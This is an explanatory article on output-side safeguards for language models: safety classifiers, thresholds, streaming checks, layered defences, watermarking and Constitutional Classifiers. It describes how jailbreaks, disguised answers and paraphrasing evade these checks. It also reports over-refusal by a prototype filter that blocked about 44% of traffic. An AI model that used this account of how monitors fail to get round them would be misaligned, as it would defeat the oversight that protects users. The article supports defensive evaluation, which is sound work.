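# Output-side safeguards for language models: detection, intervention and watermarking

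## What an output-side safeguard is and why a system needs one

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns it learned from a large body of existing text. Companies offer these models to the public as chatbots and coding assistants, and increasingly as agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Providers build protections, called safeguards or guardrails, around the models. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. An output-side safeguard is any check or mark that acts on what the model generates, rather than on its prompt, training or tools.

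An output-side safeguard has up to three functions. Detection decides whether generated content is harmful, copied, private or false. If it is, the system can intervene by blocking the answer, stopping it halfway, correcting it or warning the user. Watermarking uses a secret key to place a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, so that whoever holds the key can later test whether a passage came from that model.

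### The output as one module of four

*Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) places these functions within a system of four modules. The input module receives and filters prompts. The language-model module consists of the trained model and its training data. The toolchain module covers the software and hardware used to build and run the model, plus outside tools such as web services. The output module returns the final response. Sorting risks by module helps an engineer trace a fault to its source. The fix for a leaked email address, for instance, may be a better prompt filter, training that protects privacy or a repair to a tool.

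Cui and colleagues describe defences for each module and assert that unsafe content may still reach the output after extensive work on the other three modules. They offer no measurements to support this claim. It needs them because an extra check takes computing time and will sometimes block a harmless answer.

A system needs output-side safeguards partly because models still answer some requests they were trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes preparing a model with advanced hacking skills for release, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse.) Training therefore failed to stop 8.5% of the requests. The tests use hard cases by design, so little can be inferred from this figure about ordinary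 traffic, but determined attackers also send hard cases.

Prompt filters miss some harmful answers for a different reason, which is that they run before the model has written anything. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes conversations that escalate slowly, role-play that drifts, and a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. The model may also be reading web pages or documents that the user didn't write, and these can contain planted instructions.

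Better training might one day nearly eliminate this leakage, but some faults arise only when the model generates text. Cui and colleagues explain that a model can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce a private detail when given the words that preceded it there. Equally innocent prompts can produce false claims. In its first demonstration, Google's chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes fabrication as a normal failure of generative systems, separate from any attack, and lists citation checks and review before use among the remedies. Training can make such errors rarer, but finding one in a particular answer requires checking that answer.

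The need to mark a text's origin is a little weaker as an argument for output-side safeguards because marking does not strictly have to happen during generation. A provider can open every answer with a phrase identifying the writer as an AI assistant, but Cui and colleagues point out that a user can easily delete it. A mark that stays with the text has to be in the wording, and some methods put it there by swapping synonyms in finished text. The provider does have to mark the text before releasing it, since afterwards nobody knows which documents to mark.

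A provider can also update output checks without retraining the model, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes, and can use different checks in different products. The provider loses this advantage when people download a model and run it on their own computers, because they then decide whether any check runs.

### Tokens, sampling and thresholds

A model writes in tokens, units that average about three-quarters of an English word. At each step it computes a next-token distribution, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

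p(passage) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The system then has to pick a token. It could always take the most likely one, but most systems sample instead, choosing at random while favoring likelier tokens. Two common variants are top-k sampling, which considers only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling, which considers the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a set total. Random sampling makes the writing more varied. It also adds to the risk of false statements, according to Cui and colleagues, and it means that the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next.

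Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible next tokens. After "the capital of France is", nearly all the probability sits on one token and entropy is close to zero. After "my favourite season is", several tokens are plausible and entropy is higher. A watermark hides a pattern in the choice of tokens, so it depends on having more than one plausible token to choose from.

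Detection usually relies on a classifier, a model that gives content a score for belonging to a category such as "harmful". The provider sets a threshold, and the system flags content that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of undesirable texts that the classifier correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both rates. Some false positives occur because a harmless text contains a word that can be harmful in other contexts. Lenin and colleagues found that classifiers wrongly flagged "kill the lights" and "coke" meaning the drink. Other false positives are acceptable texts that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. What to filter also depends on the product, and Cui and colleagues observe that a filter on sexual terms makes little sense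 in a medical product.

Streaming complicates the decision because most chatbots show an answer token by token while the model is still writing it. A classifier that waits for the end may flag the answer only after the user has read the harmful part. Holding back the whole answer until it has been checked avoids this, but the user waits longer. A classifier can instead score the text as it is written, but the first half of a sentence about making a chemical may lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Lenin and colleagues identify two further errors in this setting: stopping an answer that would have remained safe, and stopping a harmful one too late.

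The classifier's rule shows how a threshold can take account of time. At every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the answer so far is unsafe, and it raises a flag if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. The first condition catches very short harmful answers, which would end before a long run of high scores could build up. The second catches gradual drift but isn't triggered by a single moderate spike.

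### One answer from sampling to release

Suppose a dog owner asks a chatbot how poisonous a brand of slug pellet is. The input filter does not flag the question, so it reaches the model. The model computes a probability distribution over the first token of the reply, the system draws a token from it, and both steps repeat for each token that follows.

Modern watermarking marks text while the model samples each token. A secret key slightly biases each draw, so that over many tokens the choices follow a pattern that readers can't see.

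Next the classifier reads the answer, with the question for context. If the answer describes symptoms and tells the owner to ring a vet, the score stays below the threshold and the system releases the answer. If it instead explains how to make something more dangerous, the score crosses the threshold and intervention begins. Scoring the answer and choosing the intervention are separate decisions. In Lenin and colleagues' design, the classifier supplies only a signal, and the surrounding application chooses whether to stop the stream, substitute a safe ending, or let the answer finish and send it for review.

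That choice affects the watermark. A stock refusal typed by an engineer has no watermark because it never went through the sampler. If a second model rewrites a false sentence without using the key, the new words do not follow the watermark's pattern, so the passage contains weaker evidence of the watermark. Cui and colleagues report that paraphrasing can remove a watermark altogether. A provider that wants to correct its answers and keep them traceable therefore has to apply the watermark during rewriting too.

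The watermark test comes last, perhaps months after release, when someone brings the passage to whoever has the key. The result indicates only where the text came from, since a helpful answer about slug pellets and a dangerous one would carry the same kind of mark.

In a streamed answer, sampling, classification and release overlap. Some providers also let a slow check lag behind the text shown to the user. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal model that reasons about content from a written policy, which takes considerable time and computing. OpenAI sometimes runs this model alongside the service so that users don't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if the model finds unsafe content.

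Checking output only after it has been released is much riskier for an agent, because an agent's output includes tool calls, which are instructions to other software. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) points out that a single tool call can delete a company's database or publish a password. A provider can retract a paragraph, though the user may already have read it, but it may have no way to undo a deletion. The check on a tool call therefore has to finish before the call runs. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop what looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action before work continues. For customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops.

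Checking calls one at a time can still miss harm. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* warns that steps that each look harmless can together produce a harmful result, so the check needs some record of what the agent has already done.

### How much a second layer adds

Engineers usually justify an extra check with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this model to AI and concludes that using several imperfect protections is better than searching for a perfect one. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their miss rates.

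Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of harmful requests, and an output check would miss a harmful answer to 5% of the same requests. If the errors are independent, both fail on 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of harmful requests. Out of 100,000 such requests, 100 harmful answers reach the user. If the errors coincide, so that the check misses every harmful answer the model gives, the rate stays at 2%. All 2,000 harmful answers then reach the user, and the check blocks none of them.

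Real systems fall somewhere between the two. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two layers that face the same input:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures. If the separate rates are 2% and 5%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the joint failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.4%. The joint rate reaches its worst case, 2%, at a correlation of about 0.62, the highest these two rates allow.

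Yang measured how far the errors of different gates depart from independence, using 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which a gate should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed 5.2%. When one of the judges was paired with a set of 174 fixed text patterns, which missed 13.4% alone, only 1.3% got past both, very close to the product of their miss rates. Yang also found that a layer's score on its own is a poor guide to how much it adds to other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

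That experiment had no attacker adapting to the gates, and the pattern layer missed 52.9% of a set of cases from outside the project. Alotaibi and Ahmed did include adaptive attackers, against seven safeguards around two openly available models. Their results are harder to interpret because two runs of one attack on an unprotected model already largely agreed on which harmful requests succeeded (a correlation of 0.62), and no pair of safeguards measurably exceeded that level. Much of the overlap may reflect that some requests are easier to get answered than others. Whatever the cause, in every comparison precise enough to judge, the combined safeguards let through more than estimated from separate tests. The strongest single safeguard held one attacker to a 3% success rate, but a second attacker with a thirtieth of the budget reached 19%.

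Shared weaknesses also limit how much extra layers can help. *SAGE* (2026) proves that adding layers cannot guarantee a joint miss rate below the share of cases in which one common cause defeats them all. If 0.3% of harmful requests exploit a blind spot that every layer inherited from the same training data, adding a tenth layer will not catch them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a concern for providers that use one strong model to check another.

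An output check can end up doing the same job as the input filter. Lenin and colleagues tested theirs on matched pairs, in which one prompt has both a safe and an unsafe answer, and the first version handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It did poorly because 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so it could score well in training by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. Such a check fails on innocent-looking prompts with harmful replies, where an output layer is most needed. The researchers trained their classifier further on 106,043 answers built around its mistakes and averaged the result with the original, which removed 38% of the false positives.

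### Why most flags can be wrong

Because harmful exchanges are rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even when its detection rate is high and its false positive rate is low. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and its classifier detects 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
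|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable exchanges | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| All exchanges | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the flags are correct. If the provider closed an account for every flag, it would punish about ten innocent users for each guilty one. Asking the user to rephrase would be tolerable at the same error rate, so the severity of an intervention should depend on how reliable the flag is.

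Improving the detection rate barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Raising it from 95% to 99% adds 40 correct flags and removes no false ones. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% reduces the false flags to about 1,000, which makes nearly half of all flags correct.

Rechecking flagged exchanges with a second, slower classifier can achieve more. If it confirms 95% of the harmful exchanges among the 10,949 flagged and only 1% of the acceptable ones, about 900 correct flags and 100 false ones remain. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which small, fast classifiers select what its slower policy-reading model assesses. The estimate assumes that the second classifier doesn't wrongly flag the same innocent phrases as the first, so the independence problem applies to false positives too. OpenAI expects some false positives to affect Astra's users. The checks may slow, pause or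 stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

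## Llama Guard and later open classifiers for finished answers

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and others publish classifiers for checking model outputs. Their weights are open, so anyone can download them, run them on their own computers and train them further. Most are language models retrained to judge whether a text is safe.

### Turning a language model into a classifier

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a Meta model that judges whether a user's message or an assistant's reply is safe. Its prompt has four parts: an instruction to judge either the message or the reply, a policy that lists numbered categories of harm and explains what each forbids and allows, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, for unsafe text, lists the violated categories on the second. In one example, a user asks how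 to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The right verdict is "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning.

The verdict also supplies a score. "Safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token can be compared with a threshold. Suppose that for some answer the model computes raw values, called logits, of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 2.2 for "safe". Leaving aside all other tokens, the score is

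e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^2.2) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 9.03) ≈ 0.27

The answer passes at a threshold of 0.5, but a provider with a threshold of 0.2 flags it. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits, so 5.0 and 6.0 would give the same score.

Thresholds are easier to choose when a classifier is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are unsafe. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured the gap between classifiers' confidence and their accuracy on three sets of answers. The gap averages about 14 percentage points for Llama Guard 4, Meta's 2025 version, and 9 for the largest model in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family. Providers can't correct errors made with high confidence by moving the threshold slightly.

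### From word lists to Llama Guard

The simplest filters look for forbidden words. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* still lets customers add their own lists of terms, and exact matching remains useful for some jobs, such as filtering copied code in GitHub Copilot. But a word list can't distinguish a threat from a news report about one. Trained classifiers are better at this. One early example, Google's Perspective API, scores online comments for insults, threats and other kinds of toxicity.

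Microsoft's service also grades the severity of content. It uses four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four severity levels, from safe to high, numbered 0, 2, 4 and 6 in Microsoft's *Public Preview*. By default, it filters text at medium severity and above. Severity is different from the score in the worked example, which measures the classifier's confidence, since a classifier can be almost certain that a remark is a very mild insult.

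By 2023 a developer could also give GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading general model, a written policy and have it classify text without further training. In December 2023, Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard as an alternative to existing moderation services, which they said enforced fixed policies, did not distinguish between users and assistants, and did not give customers the models themselves. They compared Llama Guard with GPT-4, among others.

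To train Llama Guard, Meta's researchers took opening prompts from a dataset that Anthropic had collected, generated both compliant and refusing answers with Meta's models, and had in-house experts label 13,997 prompts and answers. The safety policy had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The data included 4,292 answers about criminal planning but only 96 about self-harm. The researchers used three-quarters of the data to train a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the learned numbers whose count gives a model's size.

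On the remaining answers, Llama Guard scored 0.953 on a measure that summarises accuracy across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.769 and Perspective 0.699. The comparison favoured Llama Guard because the test used the policy Meta had trained it on. For example, OpenAI's service had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.060 on answers in that category, while Llama Guard scored 0.716.

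### Can one policy suit every application?

A writing assistant for novelists has to produce violent scenes that a homework helper for children should not. Even a cautious rule can be wrong for some services. Under Llama Guard's policy, any reply to a suicidal user is inappropriate unless it links to health resources, however supportive it is, but a crisis line with trained counsellors might want a different rule.

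The usual answer to this objection is to let each developer change the policy, which the classifier takes as input. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the correct verdict to "safe". The model therefore had to base its verdict on the policy it was given rather than on a memorised list. They then tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's test set of prompts. Supplying OpenAI's categories raised the score only from 0.837 to 0.847. Adding a few examples for each category raised it to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's service.

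OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the developer supplies a policy each time the model runs, and the model reasons about it before giving a verdict. The developer can therefore change a rule by editing the policy. OpenAI tested the models with several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the reference labels under all of them. On this test, the models beat the company's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking. However, TechInformed reports OpenAI's caveat that classifiers trained on many labelled examples can still do better on some complex risks.

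Some classifiers combine the two approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) has a built-in list of more than 20 categories, which users of the full version can redefine in ordinary language. But Dong and colleagues point out that Llama Guard's reliability depends on how well the model understands the categories it receives, and the same is true of any classifier that takes its policy as an input. Developers also don't know a new rule's error rates until someone tests it on labelled examples.

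Qwen3Guard offers a simpler form of adjustment, a third label, "controversial", for content that some applications would allow and others wouldn't. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, so that one leaned towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". The team labelled an example controversial when the two models disagreed. Providers can treat controversial content as unsafe in strict mode or as safe in loose mode. Qwen3Guard also names the type of harm, so a provider could tolerate controversial violence but not controversial advice on self-harm.

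The choice between strict and loose mode can change a classifier's score substantially. Most tests report F1, which combines the detection rate with precision (the share of flags that are correct) and is high only when both are high. In *CHILLGuard* (2026), which tests classifiers on detailed categories of harm in Chinese, the smallest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 71.8 in strict mode and 51.4 in loose mode on one group of five categories.

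### Scores on answers

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 classifiers on 5,000 answers to prompts in English and Chinese. Of these answers, 45% were unsafe. The table shows F1 scores for some of the classifiers. It also includes results from Lek and colleagues on two older English datasets, BeaverTails and XSTest-Response, and on their own classifier, LLaDA-Guard.

| Classifier (parameters) | TRACE, English | TRACE, Chinese | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response |
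|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard (8B) | 85.2 | 88.7 | – | – |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 82.8 | 88.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 82.1 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 92.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 79.8 | 85.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 79.4 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 68.1 | 74.7 | 84.1 | 94.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 64.0 | 59.9 | 69.8 | 89.0 |
| Llama Guard (7B) | 34.2 | 36.2 | – | – |
| LLaDA-Guard (8B) | – | – | 82.2 | 92.8 |

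YuFeng-XGuard scores highest on TRACE, but the test may favour it because the unsafe prompts came from S-Eval, an earlier dataset that several of YuFeng-XGuard's developers had also worked on. The labels were decided by a vote among three language models, including a Qwen model, which could help Qwen3Guard. WildGuard has a similar advantage on XSTest-Response, which its developers created. It scores highest there and much lower on TRACE.

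A classifier's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. The smallest Qwen3Guard beats Llama Guard 4 on TRACE and BeaverTails with a twentieth of the parameters. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an even smaller classifier, with 0.3 billion parameters, which averages 82.7 on answers, against 84.1 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Reasoning before giving a label doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model that outputs only a label averages 77.3, slightly more than the 76.6 of a 3-billion-parameter model that reasons first.

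The Qwen team's own results are fairly reliable. Its headline average for the largest model on English answers, 83.9, uses whichever mode did better on each of seven datasets, but using strict mode throughout only lowers it to 83.6. Lek and colleagues also got scores nearly identical to the team's for the model on BeaverTails and XSTest-Response.

On a third dataset, SafeRLHF, Llama Guard 4 scores 42.5 in the Qwen team's test and 87.6 in Lek and colleagues'. The difference probably comes from how each team selected or labelled the examples. Lek and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 pairs and kept only prompts that had both a safe and an unsafe answer. Scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable even when the dataset has the same name.

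Results across languages are also mixed. The original Llama Guard's training examples were all in English, and its makers did not promise that it would work in other languages. On a multilingual set of answers in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Llama Guard 4 scores 66.4 in English but 46.8 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard scores 78.9 and 77.5. Yet on TRACE, all of the 18 classifiers except Llama Guard 4 did better on Chinese answers than on English ones. The Chinese and English prompts were separate samples, so the Chinese answers may have been easier to judge.

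Attackers can lower all these scores. When Wu and colleagues looked only at answers to one type of disguised request, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 fell to 35.2 and PolyGuard's to 29.9.

### What a classifier gains and loses by seeing the prompt

Some answers can't be understood without the question. "Yes, but double the amount" could be about a cake or a poison. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports results for classifiers that judged replies without seeing the prompts. The middle-sized Qwen3Guard missed 33% of the harmful replies, and Llama Guard 4 missed 69%. The test was also designed to be difficult, so the missing prompts may account for only part of these misses.

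An unsafe prompt can also lead a classifier to flag a safe answer. Lek and colleagues paired each of 250 safe answers with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and asked classifiers to judge only the answer. The verdicts should have stayed the same, but with the unsafe prompt the share of answers flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 13 for Llama Guard 4. Lenin and colleagues found the same shortcut in the first version of HaloGuard. A classifier may therefore flag a model's refusal because the user asked for something harmful.

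Two classifiers in the experiment, Google's ShieldGemma and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, use separate instructions for judging prompts and answers, and their verdicts hardly changed. Consistency alone doesn't make a classifier good, however, and no version of ShieldGemma scored above 69 on BeaverTails.

LLaDA-Guard tackles the problem by changing what the model predicts. Most classifiers read the conversation and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the answer and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the answer is unsafe and once on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is

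log p(answer | prompt, unsafe) − log p(answer | prompt, safe)

A positive score means that "unsafe" explains the wording better. The prompt still provides context, but every hidden word of the answer contributes to the score. Attaching an unsafe prompt increased flags by only 6 points. When Lek and colleagues had the same trained model predict the label directly, its F1 on XSTest-Response dropped from 92.8 to 85.1, so the scoring method accounts for much of its performance there.

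Checking answers only when the prompt looks harmful can save computing, but it misses harmful answers to prompts that look harmless. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) tested this rule on human-labelled conversations. The rule caught 77.3% of the harmful answers, and only 12.8% of the answers it selected for review were harmful. It missed all 32 harmful answers that followed prompts with a severity of zero.

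### Harmless text that classifiers flag

YuFeng-XGuard had the best balance of errors on TRACE's answers, but it flagged 14.8% of the safe ones and missed 10.6% of the unsafe ones. In the imaginary service from the previous section, with 1,000 harmful exchanges among 10 million, those rates would produce about 1.5 million false flags and 894 correct ones.

Real traffic is mostly easier than TRACE. The classifier in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.04% of replies to ordinary questions about maths, programming and general knowledge, and the best versions of Qwen3Guard did about as well. At 0.04%, the imaginary service would have about 4,000 false flags. If the classifier still caught 894 harmful exchanges, nearly one flag in five would be correct. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the text it was measured on.

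Harmless text on sensitive subjects falls between these extremes. Lek and colleagues tested harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 6.8% of them, LLaDA-Guard 12.1%, the largest Qwen3Guard 19.8% and WildGuard 23.0%. The rates for answers could differ from these rates for prompts. Although Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest harmless prompts, it also misses many harmful answers. *Exstill* (2026), a chip maker's paper, also found that it scored 13 to 15 F1 points below the middle-sized Qwen3Guard in English.

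Whether a classifier seems to block too much or too little can depend on the test. Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma blocked far too much safe content. Lek and colleagues found that the smallest version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2.5% of the harmless prompts but missed most of the harmful answers in BeaverTails. The two teams used different texts and may also have converted the model's output into verdicts differently.

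*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* notes that answers such as refusals, safety advice and educational explanations may contain harmful-sounding words, and suggests that classifiers may need special adjustment for such answers. In medicine, for example, a useful warning about an overdose has to mention the drug and the dose. None of these tests gives a separate false positive rate for harmless medical answers, so a health service would have to measure its own.

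There is some evidence of over-flagging in a commercial product. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) tested several chatbots on harmless science questions that could only be answered properly with numbers, such as temperatures or volumes. ChatGPT failed on more than half. Its pictures were often correct while the text beside them lacked those details. This suggests that a filter removed the details after the model had written them, but the model itself may have left them out.

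### Judging an answer before it is finished

All these classifiers can classify a complete answer. A developer could check a streamed answer by running an ordinary classifier repeatedly on the growing text, but each run would process the beginning again. Qwen3Guard has a separate version, Stream, which adds a small component to the language model to classify every new token without reprocessing the earlier ones. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also check answers during generation.

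To train Stream, the Qwen team needed to know where in each harmful answer the harm began. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. This test alone would sometimes mark the harm too early, because a model may turn an innocent opening into something harmful. The team also used a larger model to check whether the text up to that point was already unsafe. They marked the first token that met both conditions as the start of the harm.

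Stream raises a flag only when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. It is a little less accurate than the version for finished text. On English answers, the largest Stream model averages 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the finished-text version. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, Stream's first flag fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well when the text included the model's reasoning, which tends to be long and disorganised, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

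## Constitutional Classifiers: stopping an answer while it is being written

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its own streaming classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a narrower job than Qwen3Guard's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses much less compute. Each paper tests more than one system, and the best-known figures for refusals, compute use and resistance to attack come from different systems.

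### Universal jailbreaks and the written constitution

Sharma and colleagues set out to prevent universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They argue that a single leaked answer is of limited use to a novice, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell good instructions from bad ones. A universal jailbreak removes both obstacles. A system can leak some harmful information and still meet the goal of preventing universal jailbreaks. This goal also offers less protection against an expert who needs help with only one step.

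The classifiers get their name from a constitution, a set of written rules listing what to block and what to allow. In the constitution for chemical weapons, blocked categories include acquiring restricted chemicals and producing them on a larger scale, while allowed categories include common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry. Without the allowed list, a classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry could learn to block chemistry in general. Anthropic's classifiers learn the constitution from training examples, so changing a rule means generating new examples and retraining. Llama Guard instead takes its policy as an input each time it runs.

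Nearly all the harmful examples are synthetic. Anthropic took a model it had trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and had it write questions for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in known kinds of jailbreak. They also gave a model descriptions of existing attacks and asked it to invent more. To reduce false positives, they added a large pool of harmless conversations, which came from contractors rather than customers.

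### A score at every token

The first version has an input classifier that checks the prompt and an output classifier that checks the answer without seeing the prompt. After every token, the output classifier produces a score that estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given what the model has written so far. If the score crosses a threshold, the system stops the stream, and the user keeps whatever has already appeared.

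In training, the output classifier minimises

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the score after token t. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty equal to −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The next-token term rewards ordinary text prediction, which helps keep the classifier from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ is the weight of this term.

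Scoring each token separately doesn't quite match how the system is used, where one high score ends the answer and later low scores can't reverse that. During training, the researchers therefore replaced pₜ with the highest score so far. They did this gradually because a maximum gives the classifier feedback from only one token at a time, which can make early training unstable.

### The bounty programme and its 44% refusal rate

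To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne to attack it, and estimates that 183 of them took an active part. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's answer on a checklist of relevant facts.

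None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all their reports.

A programming error let the service keep sending harmful answers for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged them. As a result, one report at first seemed to show that the system had been completely defeated.

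The scoring could both overstate and understate what attackers were able to extract. Many successful attacks earned marks with long, rambling answers, which the researchers believe were less useful than their marks suggest. But participants were paid once their answers contained half of the full detail, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

Sharma and colleagues also estimate how much partial success would help an attacker. If someone has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present this calculation only as an illustration. A real attacker could retry a failed step, and a trick that works on one step may well work on the next.

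The prototype's main drawback was that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. No company could offer a product that refuses so often, so the bounty results show only that a very strict filter can withstand a few thousand hours of attack.

The better-known figures come from a later version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 real conversations, and required 23.7% more computation. For this version, the researchers wrote a longer list of permitted subjects, built the classifiers from a smaller model and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests without human attackers, which included techniques absent from the training data, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to below 5%. The classifiers did worse than average on chemistry questions, and when the researchers applied the improved method to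 the prototype's constitution, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

The same paper measures what each layer adds, using a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% of the time against one with it. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other layers.

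### Reading the answer beside its prompt

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two general weaknesses in the two-classifier design. Some attackers hid a harmful request from the input classifier. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which then looked harmless to the output classifier because that classifier wasn't given the prompt.

Disguising an answer makes the model less accurate, because it has to solve the problem and hide the solution at once. Claude Opus 4 normally answers 74.2% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49% under one of these attacks and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it implies that attackers can look for methods that reduce accuracy less.

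The remedy was an exchange classifier, which replaces the two separate classifiers with one that sees both sides of the conversation. It first scores the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it scores each batch of new tokens together with the prompt and the answer so far. The system stores its earlier calculations, so it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each batch. The existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so it needed no special training.

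Lek and colleagues found that an unsafe prompt can bias a classifier against a safe answer. This matters less here because a user loses little when the classifier blocks an answer that already refuses, for example, a question about weapons. The exchange classifier blocked 0.038% of real traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design.

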